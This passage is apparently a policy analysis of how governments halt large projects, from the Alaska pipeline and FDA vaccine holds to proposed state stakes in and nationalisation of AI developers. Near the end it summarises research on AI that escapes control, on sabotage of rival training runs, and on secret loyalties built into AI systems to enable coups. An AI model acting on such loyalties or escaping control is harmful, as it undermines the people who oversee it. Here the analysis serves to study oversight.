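The last provision mattered because a preliminary injunction had held up the pipeline from 1970 to 1972, before any court had issued a final ruling. Officials could no longer choose whether to allow the pipeline, but they still controlled how the companies built it and could change the route or the permits to protect the environment.

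Congress tried something similar in 1976 for a pipeline to carry Alaska's natural gas. The president would choose the project and Congress would ratify his choice. Environmental Law Reporter's *The Selection of an Alaskan Natural Gas Pipeline* notes that the law exempted the process from judicial review but provided for public hearings on the environmental effects. Companies never built the Alaskan section of the chosen route because they couldn't finance it, a problem the exemption from judicial review didn't solve.

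A bar on judicial review can also protect a government order to stop an activity, as the exemption for export control decisions protected the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

### What the delay achieved

The litigation delayed the permits for more than three and a half years, and the pipeline the companies then built was much better than their original design. They had planned to bury nearly all of it, but the oil comes out of the ground hot, and much of the route crosses permafrost, soil that stays frozen all year. In 1970 Arthur Lachenbruch of the US Geological Survey calculated that a buried hot pipe would thaw an area 20 to 30 feet across within a few years. The soil could then sink and leave the pipe without support.

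The final design put about 420 of the pipeline's 800 miles above ground. Many of the supports contain tubes that draw heat out of the soil, and the pipe can slide sideways on them. When a magnitude 7.9 earthquake struck along the route in 2002, the pipeline didn't leak.

The injunction ensured that nobody started building before the engineers had an answer to the permafrost problem, while at Fermi 1 construction continued throughout the litigation. The courts deserve only part of the credit, because government scientists had found the problem themselves and the Interior Department might have insisted on changes anyway.

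Congress also used the time to settle Alaska Native land claims, in December 1971. The 1973 statute made the pipeline's owners liable for damage along the route regardless of fault, up to a limit that is now $350 million per incident.

Because of the delay, no Alaskan oil reached the market through the pipeline until 1977. The companies had originally hoped to finish by 1972, before the embargo, but thawing ground might have broken the pipe they first planned. Opponents had wanted a closer look at a route through Canada, which would have avoided the need for tankers. The statute left that question unresolved because it barred suits before an appeals court had ruled on the environmental study. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez, loaded with oil from the pipeline, ran aground and caused the project's worst spill.

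### What Congress could withhold from AI companies

Frontier developers are in much the same position as the oil companies, because most of their money is private. The $864 million that the government invested in the airliner is worth roughly $7 billion today. Four technology companies planned to spend that much every four days in 2026, mostly on data centres. If Congress refused every federal AI appropriation, the largest training runs would probably continue.

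Congress could still withhold some useful support, most obviously government contracts, though Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. It could also refuse to fund the Genesis Mission's scientific platform, or loans and grants to build data centres. These losses would inconvenience developers, but few of the largest would have to stop work. A company that came to rely on federal loan guarantees would be more exposed.

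Tax relief is probably worth more than any of this. Since 2025, a company that buys $10 billion of chips has been able to deduct the full amount in the first year, which can cut that year's federal tax bill by $2.1 billion. Without this relief, it could still deduct the amount over several years, so the main benefit is getting the money sooner. Unlike the airliner's funding, which needed a vote every year, the relief continues until Congress passes a law to end it.

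A private project stops only if a law forbids it, and Congress can change that law. Congress could go beyond single disputes, such as the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines, and exempt a class of data centres from environmental suits. That would be harder to defend than the 1973 statute because it would cover buildings that nobody has yet designed, while the statute covered one pipeline along a route that officials had studied for two years.

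Stopping a private AI project is harder for Congress than stopping a public one. From January 2027, the new Democratic majority in either chamber could refuse to fund the Genesis Mission, and it would not need Trump's consent. Halting one privately funded training run would require both chambers to pass a law and either get his signature or override his veto.

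## Operation Warp Speed: a crash programme whose regulator could still say no

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's 2020 programme for a Covid-19 vaccine, comes closer than any other precedent to combining speed with a working power to halt. Congress had stopped the supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it. This time the government paid generously, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept its legal power to stop a trial and to keep a vaccine off the market. The FDA held up one of the leading candidates for weeks during President Trump's re-election campaign, when he badly wanted a vaccine.

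### How money bought speed

The Defense and Health Departments launched Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. They wanted 300 million doses, the first by January 2021, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). A vaccine company normally finishes one stage of development before paying for the next, partly because later stages are expensive and the vaccine may fail. The government took on much of that financial risk, so companies could work on several stages at once.

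GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) records that officials awarded about $12.8 billion to six companies between March and November 2020. The awards covered development work and an initial 600 million doses. The government paid five of the companies for reaching milestones, whether or not the FDA authorised their vaccines, so they could start manufacturing during the trials and throw the doses away if a vaccine failed. The sixth, Pfizer, took no development money. The government agreed to pay it $19.50 a dose, but only once the FDA had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it.

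By December 2020 officials had also used the Defense Production Act to give priority to 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies.

The companies saved more time by overlapping their trials. A phase 1 trial tests safety in a small group, and a phase 3 trial tests a vaccine on thousands of people. Every company that reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. One spent three weeks reviewing data that it might normally have studied for six months. But all of these companies collected early safety results from a small group before they began a large trial.

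The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. But the programme missed its production target, since companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January.

The development money also gave the government more information about the companies' work. The five companies that accepted it let officials into their factories, while Pfizer, which had paid for its own research, shared much less. Frontier AI developers are in Pfizer's position because their funding is mostly private.

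### Who could overrule the FDA

A company may not sell a new vaccine in the United States without an FDA licence or, in a declared emergency, an emergency use authorisation. To issue an authorisation, the FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the vaccine may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A company must also notify the FDA before it tests a vaccine on people, and the FDA has 30 days to object. The voluntary review of AI models also lasts up to 30 days, but an FDA objection is binding. The FDA can also order a hold once a trial is under way.

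The FDA was less independent than these powers suggest. It is part of the Health Department, which was running Warp Speed with the Pentagon. The law gives the emergency power to the health secretary, who delegates it to the FDA, and the president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner. In 2011 a health secretary publicly overruled the FDA on sales of an emergency contraceptive. Trump's health secretary, Alex Azar, could probably have authorised a vaccine against the FDA's advice, so a refusal by the FDA would have held only if overruling it looked too damaging.

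### Three halts

| What stopped | Dates | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's US trial | 6 September to 23 October 2020 | 47 days | One volunteer's neurological illness |
| Johnson & Johnson's trials | 12 to 23 October 2020 | 11 days | One volunteer's unexplained illness |
| Use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | 13 to 23 April 2021 | 10 days | Six cases of a rare blood clot |

AstraZeneca, which was working with the University of Oxford, stopped its trials worldwide after a British volunteer developed symptoms of an inflamed spinal cord. The British trial resumed on 12 September, according to Michigan Public's *AstraZeneca Resumes Its COVID-19 Vaccine Trials In The U.K* (2020). The FDA kept the American trial on hold. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said the agency didn't yet know what had caused the illness, Reuters reported. By late October the United States was the only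 country where the trial was still suspended, according to AFP's *Clinical trial for AstraZeneca/Oxford Covid-19 vaccine has resumed in US* (2020).

The FDA eventually agreed with the other regulators that the trial was safe to resume (University of Oxford, *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume*, 2020). It took six weeks longer than they did, which is a long time in a pandemic. The hold also set AstraZeneca back because its 30,000-person American trial had been running for only about a week when it stopped (Fortune, 2020). The FDA never authorised the vaccine, though the delay was only one of the company's problems.

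Drug Discovery and Development reported that Azar cited the hold on television as proof that the government was going "by the book". The government's contract with AstraZeneca also supported the FDA, since it let the Pentagon end the deal if the FDA held up the company's trials for long enough.

Johnson & Johnson paused its trials without an order from the FDA. According to its statement (Johnson & Johnson, 2020), the company had written guidelines for such pauses in advance and normally doesn't announce them. A board of independent experts reviewed the illness that prompted the pause and recommended resuming the trials, and the company began preparing to do so after consulting the FDA. OpenAI and Anthropic decided themselves whether to resume after their pauses in 2026.

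By April 2021 Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, announced that six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare brain clot with low blood platelets after receiving it. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention only recommended a pause, but vaccination sites across the country stopped using the vaccine almost at once. The FDA could have revoked the authorisation if they hadn't. According to the FDA, the agencies knew of 15 cases when they lifted the pause, and they added a warning. In May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take a different COVID-19 vaccine.

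A trial could hardly have found these clots. Johnson & Johnson planned to enrol up to 60,000 people and give half of them the vaccine. At a rate of six cases in 6.8 million doses, about 0.03 cases would be expected among 30,000 vaccinated people. The agencies caught the clots because doctors reported illnesses after vaccination to a national database.

### The fight over two months

By September 2020 many people suspected that the White House would push a vaccine out before the election on 3 November. Six in ten Americans said in an Axios/Ipsos poll that they wouldn't rush to get a newly approved vaccine, Fortune reported. On 8 September the chief executives of nine drug companies promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Seven industry executives had warned against political interference a week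 earlier, Dyer notes in *Covid-19*.

The FDA was meanwhile drafting guidance for applicants. It wanted companies to have followed at least half of their volunteers for at least two months after the final dose. Most side effects appear within about six weeks, according to GAO. GBH's *FDA releases long awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) reports that the FDA also wanted at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group. Without enough severe cases, nobody could tell whether a vaccine prevented serious illness.

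The two-month standard made a vaccine before the election very unlikely. On 5 October the New York Times reported that Mark Meadows, Trump's chief of staff, and other White House officials were blocking the guidance, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. The next morning the FDA put five pages of the same advice into briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Later that day the White House budget office cleared the full guidance. Two unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had blocked it. AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) reported that Trump called the guidance "just another political hit job".

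Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) points out that the guidance wasn't legally binding. The FDA could have departed from it, but after publication anyone could check whether a vaccine had met the standard. The companies' pledge wasn't binding either, but it would have made an early application embarrassing. On 16 October Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said his company wouldn't apply until late November, when it expected to have the two months of data.

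Pfizer applied on 20 November. It had counted 8 cases of Covid-19 among vaccinated volunteers and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size. The vaccine's efficacy, the share of cases it prevents, was therefore about 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. In June the FDA had asked for at least 50 per cent.

The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December. The Washington Post reported that Meadows had told Hahn that day to finish by the evening or resign, but Hahn disputed this account. If the report was true, the pressure sped up the authorisation by a few hours at most, since the FDA's outside advisers had already voted in favour.

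A more serious complaint is that the FDA was too slow. Britain authorised the same vaccine nine days earlier, at a time when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 on many days. Doses stayed scarce for months, so an earlier authorisation would probably have saved some lives, but fewer than the death toll suggests. The FDA accepted the delay partly because the vaccine could only save lives if people were willing to take it.

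### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA had done much worse that spring. On 28 March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had been promoting, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. The evidence came mostly from laboratory work and small, badly controlled studies. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that develops medicines for emergencies, later said in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pressed for even wider access. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. By then a large British trial had found no benefit for hospital patients, and the FDA was also worried about harm to the heart.

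The FDA had the same commissioner, president and emergency statute for hydroxychloroquine as for the vaccines, so legal power alone doesn't explain why it resisted pressure over the vaccines. With hydroxychloroquine, no company had to complete a new trial before the FDA decided. A government agency had requested the authorisation, and the FDA had published no evidence standard that the drug would visibly fail to meet. Doctors could already prescribe the drug because it was on sale for other diseases, so refusing to authorise it would have achieved less than refusing a vaccine. The FDA may also have learned from the embarrassment over hydroxychloroquine.

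### Immunity from lawsuits

In March 2020 Azar, the health secretary, used a 2005 law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, to protect vaccine makers and other companies from claims for damages over products used in the emergency. An injured person could sue a vaccine maker only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Anyone else seeking compensation had to apply to a federal programme, which has turned down most of the claims it has decided.

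Like the cap on claims for nuclear accidents, the immunity persuaded private companies to take part and left the public more dependent on the regulator. But it covered only vaccines that the FDA had licensed, authorised or allowed into a trial, so a company that bypassed the FDA would have lost its protection. The liability shield in the Defense Production Act has no such safety condition.

### Would the same power work for AI?

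The FDA's greatest advantage was that, by law, a vaccine stayed off the market until the agency authorised it, so the company had to bring its data and wait. An American AI developer can release a model whenever it likes, so officials who object have to find a law quickly, as Lutnick did with Fable 5. The FDA can also object before a company tests an experimental vaccine on anyone. A rule limited to the release of AI models would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

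An agreed endpoint is harder to copy for AI. Trump could complain about the requirement for two months of data, but he couldn't claim that three weeks of data met it. The US government has published no comparable pass mark for AI. The NSA's benchmark only selects models for review, and developers can change the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Officials could agree with developers on a specific test, such as whether a model can break into a realistic copy of a company's network. The result would be weaker evidence than a vaccine trial provides, because the trial measures the illness that the vaccine is meant to prevent, while nobody can ethically run a trial of a real catastrophe.

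Some AI failures will also be too rare for pre-release tests to catch, as the blood clots were. Monitoring worked for the vaccine because the harm came one patient at a time, and six cases were enough to justify a pause. A single failure of a powerful model could harm thousands of people before anyone had a second case to compare it with.

AI companies could set up something like the monitoring boards fairly soon. In a vaccine trial, the board can see who received the vaccine while the company's study team can't, so the people with money at stake don't see the results first. In March 2021 the federal board that oversaw several of the American trials told officials that AstraZeneca had publicised outdated results, and within days the company lowered its efficacy figure from 79 to 76 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host outside evaluators. But a developer sees its own test results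 first, and the evaluators' influence will depend on whether they can publish a disagreement and whether anyone has to act on it.

Vaccine makers needed public trust because healthy people had to volunteer for an injection. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots despite public support for stricter rules, so AI companies need that trust less. Banks and hospitals are more cautious buyers, so public concern could still affect a developer that depends on their business.

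Warp Speed also made each halt less disruptive by supporting six vaccines. The FDA could hold up AstraZeneca's vaccine while Pfizer's and Moderna's went ahead, and the pause of Johnson & Johnson's in April 2021 left Americans with two others. The United States could likewise stop one frontier model while others remained available, but it would find it much harder to stop all of them over a danger they share.

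The vaccine effort was an international race too. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before running a large trial, and China was already giving unproven vaccines to soldiers and some workers. The FDA didn't lower its standard to keep up. Keeping the standard was easier than it would be with AI, because a Russian vaccine posed no threat to Americans, whereas officials such as Clayton fear what a rival could do with a more powerful model.

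## Government shareholdings and nationalisation of AI companies

By December 2026 the second Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 private companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't among them, but Trump had said he might add them.

Owning shares in AI companies could in principle give the government the oversight that making AI a national priority has not. But most of its publicised stakes are 10 per cent or less, and the largest gives it very little control.

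### What the government got from Intel

In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to sell the US government 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9 per cent stake, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The government paid with subsidies it had already promised Intel, mostly under a 2022 law to bring chip factories back to the United States. Intel described the stake as passive, with no seat on the board and no "governance or information rights". The government must also vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions.

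The government's stake in Intel comes with one deterrent against Intel giving up majority control of its chip factories. If Intel does so, the government can buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* cites a Bloomberg estimate that the original stake was worth $36 billion in April 2026, or about $83 a share. At that price, the extra shares would cost Intel's other owners roughly $15 billion.

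On paper, the government had more control over Intel before it became a shareholder. The original subsidies came with conditions on labour, apprenticeships, share buybacks and excess profits, but Particle.news' *U.S. Takes 10% Intel Stake by Converting CHIPS Grants* reports that the Commerce Department agreed to treat Intel's obligations as discharged as far as the law allows.

Intel's directors had reason to fear the government before it became a shareholder. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, which record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also mention advice that "rejection will have consequences". Trump had called for the chief executive's resignation days before the deal. This pressure came from the unpaid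 subsidies and the power of the presidency, neither of which depended on the government owning shares.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Trump made a different bargain in June 2025, when he let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The government received a "golden share", which has no claim on profits but gives the president a veto over moving U.S. Steel's headquarters or production abroad, cutting its promised investment, changing its name or closing certain plants early. The president can also appoint one director. Trump could demand these terms because Section 721 of the Defense Production Act let him block the purchase.

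The veto worked within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel reversed its decision to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick had called the company's chief executive and told him the administration wouldn't allow the stoppage.

Lutnick's threat kept a plant running, and most of the other vetoes also prevent the company from cutting back. An AI safety regulator would instead need the power to stop a training run or a release. A golden share could include a veto over any model above an agreed level of danger and a right to inspect the model first. A developer would have little reason to accept those terms without something in return, such as a federal site or a loan guarantee. The veto would also need published criteria, to avoid the objections that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic prompted.

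### Five per cent of OpenAI

According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Blindsides CEO Buddies With Plan for Wild Power Grab*, Sam Altman began proposing early in Trump's second term that OpenAI and other developers donate shares to a public fund. In June 2026, Trump told reporters that government stakes in AI companies could become "a partnership with the American public". Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the government take half ownership of the large AI companies, with seats on their boards.

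In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted the leading AI companies to give the US government a 5 per cent stake each (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company* describes the talks about OpenAI as early and conceptual, and says Altman hoped to ease tensions with an administration that had delayed some new models. A company that offers the government shares while its products await clearance may expect gentler treatment in return.

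*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in a TIME interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the frontier developers but was still undecided about government stakes. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company.

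Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had opposed government ownership twelve days earlier. According to BOL News, he told CNBC "I hope not" when asked about it, and added that he didn't want the government "to get in the middle". He also opposed regulating models before release. His department had tried in February to dictate how it could use Claude, so he evidently thinks the government can get what it needs as a customer.

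At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5 per cent stake was worth $42.6 billion. OpenAI has since sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that valuation, the same stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American. Americans couldn't spend this money unless the government sold the shares or OpenAI paid a dividend. In June Trump said that "the public will become very rich", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026).

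| Holding | Claim on profits | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 per cent | Almost nothing |
| U.S. Steel | None | Some plant closures, moves abroad and cuts in investment |
| OpenAI, if on Intel's terms | 5 per cent | Nothing about training or release |
| Sanders's proposal | 50 per cent | Potentially any major decision, depending on board seats |

The OpenAI stake would weaken oversight if it carried the same terms as the government's Intel stake. The treasury would lose $7 billion if a long pause cut the company's value by a tenth, and officials would have no vote on whether to pause. Sanders's plan would give officials votes, but the treasury would lose $70 billion from the same fall in value. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government becomes a referee with "a personal stake in the teams".

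The United States already has a similar conflict over chips. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* explains that since January 2026 the department's rules have required a share of the proceeds from some of those sales to go to the government. When officials refuse a licence for one of these sales on security grounds, the government loses that revenue.

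Trump has also considered a government stake in Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers use. That would give the treasury an interest in nearly every large training run. But he has already shown that he can have considerable influence at Nvidia without one. In November its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, and CBS News calls the White House instrumental in his return.

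The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who own no shares in OpenAI, provided a better model for oversight. In October 2025, as supervisors of charities, they let OpenAI's nonprofit parent restructure the business on conditions that included keeping a safety committee at the nonprofit with authority to halt a model's release. The committee consists of the nonprofit's own directors, so OpenAI is still largely judging itself. But the condition covers model release, the decision that matters most for safety, and neither the Intel deal nor the 5 per cent proposal does.

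### Is a public stake a bailout?

Some critics think a public stake would benefit the companies more than the public. Fortune (2026) argued in June that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year is "a bailout in a blazer". That is a fair objection to buying shares, but it is weak against Altman's proposal because the companies would donate them. The danger is that a government with $70 billion at stake might later feel obliged to rescue OpenAI.

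Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports a claim that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, made on CNBC. He said OpenAI and Anthropic talk about government involvement to shift legal liability, for example for copyright infringement. Karp isn't a neutral witness, because he sells software to many of the companies he expects to sue OpenAI and Anthropic. A minority shareholding wouldn't make the government liable for a company's infringements or protect the company from lawsuits. Full nationalisation might do both, because people can sue the federal government only where Congress has consented.

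### Thierer and Ackerman

Adam Thierer rejects state ownership in any form in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, from a "soft" version with equity stakes or profit-sharing. He argues that both replace competition with political decisions about which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would prefer broad taxes if the aim is to share the wealth, and generally applicable regulation to address the risks.

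His argument about taxes is hard to answer. A tax on profits raises money from every successful company, including ones that don't exist yet, without officials having to pick which companies to back. His faith in competition is less convincing on safety, because developers cite the race between them as one reason they move faster than they would like. Amodei and Altman have both asked for help slowing it down.

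Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should take AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He proposes using the Defense Production Act to do it. He calls AI "a weapon of mass destruction" in the hands of a few untrustworthy men, and he regards control of it as a question of sovereignty. He also points out that people outside the laboratories can't tell whether warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to attract investors.

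Ackerman is right that outsiders know too little, but a law requiring inspections would address that without changing who owns the companies. Anthropic supports a bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Ackerman is less fair when he describes this as permission to harm up to 50. The figure only sets the threshold for this special power, much as it does in California's SB 53, and ordinary law would still cover smaller harms.

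A bigger problem with his legal plan is that the requisition power in the Defense Production Act has lapsed, and nothing left in the Act transfers a company to the state. The supply chain risk rulings don't support the plan either, since they concern only what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy.

### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take control of most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. The companies' managers kept running the mills, but on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president had tried to make law, which only Congress can do.

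Lawyers now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress wants:

- When Congress has authorised an action, the president has his own powers and those of Congress, and a court will rarely stop him.
- When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
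- When the action conflicts with the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. It had also provided for requisitions in the Defense Production Act, but Truman's lawyers called that procedure too cumbersome for the emergency.

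A president who seized OpenAI today would be in a position similar to Truman's or worse, because the requisition power that Truman declined to use no longer exists. The government could argue that Congress has been silent about AI companies, which would put the seizure in the zone of twilight. The company would reply that Congress created a requisition power and then let it lapse. The company's argument seems stronger, and calling AI a national priority wouldn't change that, since steel in wartime was as important to the nation as any industry could be.

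A seizure could do lasting damage even if a court later ruled it unlawful. The steel companies got their mills back in less than two months, with little harm done. If officials copied an AI model's weights during a seizure that short, a court could order them to delete the copies but would struggle to confirm that they had.

Congress could authorise a seizure by statute, but the Fifth Amendment would still require "just compensation", which normally means market value. OpenAI is valued at $1.4 trillion and Anthropic at more than $900 billion, so seizing both would cost at least $2.3 trillion, or over two fifths of federal revenue in 2025. Sanders would avoid this cost by collecting shares as a tax. The companies would almost certainly argue in court that the tax is a taking that requires compensation.

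Stopping a company's work can cost the government far less than owning the company, so a government that only wants the power to halt work has little reason to spend $2.3 trillion on ownership. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent war work. The owners demanded compensation, but in 1958 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that they were owed none, because the government had not taken possession of the mines. By the same reasoning, a law that let officials halt a dangerous model would probably not require compensation, although the risk would be greater with a permanent ban that destroyed a company's value.

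### One national project

Another reason some people want the state to lead AI development is to reach the most powerful systems first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems that match or surpass people at every mental task. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data centre companies, and top priority for their orders under the Defense Production Act.

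The programme the commission recommended was not quite nationalisation, because the companies would have stayed private. They would, however, have depended on public money, and that kind of dependence allowed Congress to stop the supersonic airliner. But the recommendation included no safety test, and the managers of a programme created to win a race have a strong reason to keep going. The Genesis Mission later used the same comparison with the Manhattan Project but did not adopt AGI as its goal.

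In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang objected that China would not stand by while the United States built a system that could dominate China or might escape everyone's control. They expected that China would first spy on the project, then sabotage its training runs, and in the worst case might attack its data centres, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They called this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought it should discourage any country from trying for a monopoly.

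The argument assumes that rivals can see how close a project is to success and can damage it without starting a war. Both assumptions are doubtful. Important progress may come from better software, which satellite images would not show, and a developer can spread its work over many data centres. Public ownership may also make little difference. If Chinese leaders feared what OpenAI's next model could do, its private ownership would do little to reassure them, especially when the Pentagon is a customer. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to racing than to state control.

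*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, argues tentatively against merging the Western developers, mainly because a single project would concentrate power at home. A merger would end the race between those developers, which could leave more time for safety, but it might also alarm China and speed up the international race. A single project would have fewer places to guard against theft, but it would attract more determined thieves. Hadshar and Davidson found the net result of these effects hard to judge.

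*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how AI could make it easier to seize power illegally. Doing so has always required soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that do their work might not. The risk grows if the systems are loyal to one leader, if somebody has secretly built in such a loyalty, or if a small group has exclusive access to the best models. With several competing developers, people outside the group would have comparable systems and a chance of discovering a plot.

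A chief executive could also misuse exclusive access to advanced AI, but the danger is greater with a president who controls the only advanced project, because the president already commands the army and the police. This seems the best reason for the state to remain a regulator of several developers. It applies even for someone who trusts the current government, because every later president would inherit the project.

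### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate in September 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

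The bill penalises developers that refuse to take part, but a developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after an alarming result. The bill is therefore not a licensing scheme, though people sometimes describe it as one. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress within about a year. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, expressly including nationalisation.

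This order is sensible because it would give Congress evidence about the models before it decided whether to take over the companies. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act goes further on the central point, since it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model.

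### Who would oversee the state

A government that owns a company doesn't necessarily learn what the company is doing. The US Treasury took about 60 per cent of General Motors (GM) in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of roughly $10 billion, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). While the Treasury held the shares, some GM engineers were investigating ignition switches that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. GM began the recall in February 2014, two months after the Treasury's final sale, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

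The federal road safety agency had considered an investigation in 2007 and 2010, and decided against it both times. The government owned none of GM in 2007, so ownership probably doesn't explain the agency's mistake. But being the largest shareholder in 2010 didn't help the government find the defect, because the Treasury had deliberately stayed out of the company's management.

Closer involvement brings a different problem, which is that the government has to oversee itself. After the atomic monopoly ended, the government still owned the factories that made its nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department both ran them and largely judged their safety. In June 1989 two other federal agencies, the FBI and the EPA, sent armed agents to raid one of the factories, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, on suspicion of environmental crimes. The contractor that operated the plant later pleaded guilty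 and paid $18.5 million.

States had trouble enforcing their own rules at such plants. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations of pollution laws, because Congress had not clearly consented to such fines. Later that year, Congress allowed fines for hazardous waste violations. A federal AI laboratory would have the same protection, so California could not fine it for breaking SB 53 unless Congress consented. The FTC could not sue it as it could a private company, and much of its work would probably be secret.

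Congress would therefore have to build the oversight into any law that nationalised AI. It could give an independent inspectorate the power to halt training, keep it separate from the officials responsible for profits or military use, and let states enforce their safety laws against the laboratory. Congress did much less for the weapons plants, where the safety board it created in 1988 can make recommendations but can't order a shutdown.

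No comparable law governs the existing stakes, which the administration acquired without specific approval from Congress. Democrats want to know how officials prevent the stakes from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions, and DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate in 2027. The most revealing account so far of how the government got its Intel shares has come from a lawsuit by Intel's other shareholders, who would not exist if the company were fully nationalised.
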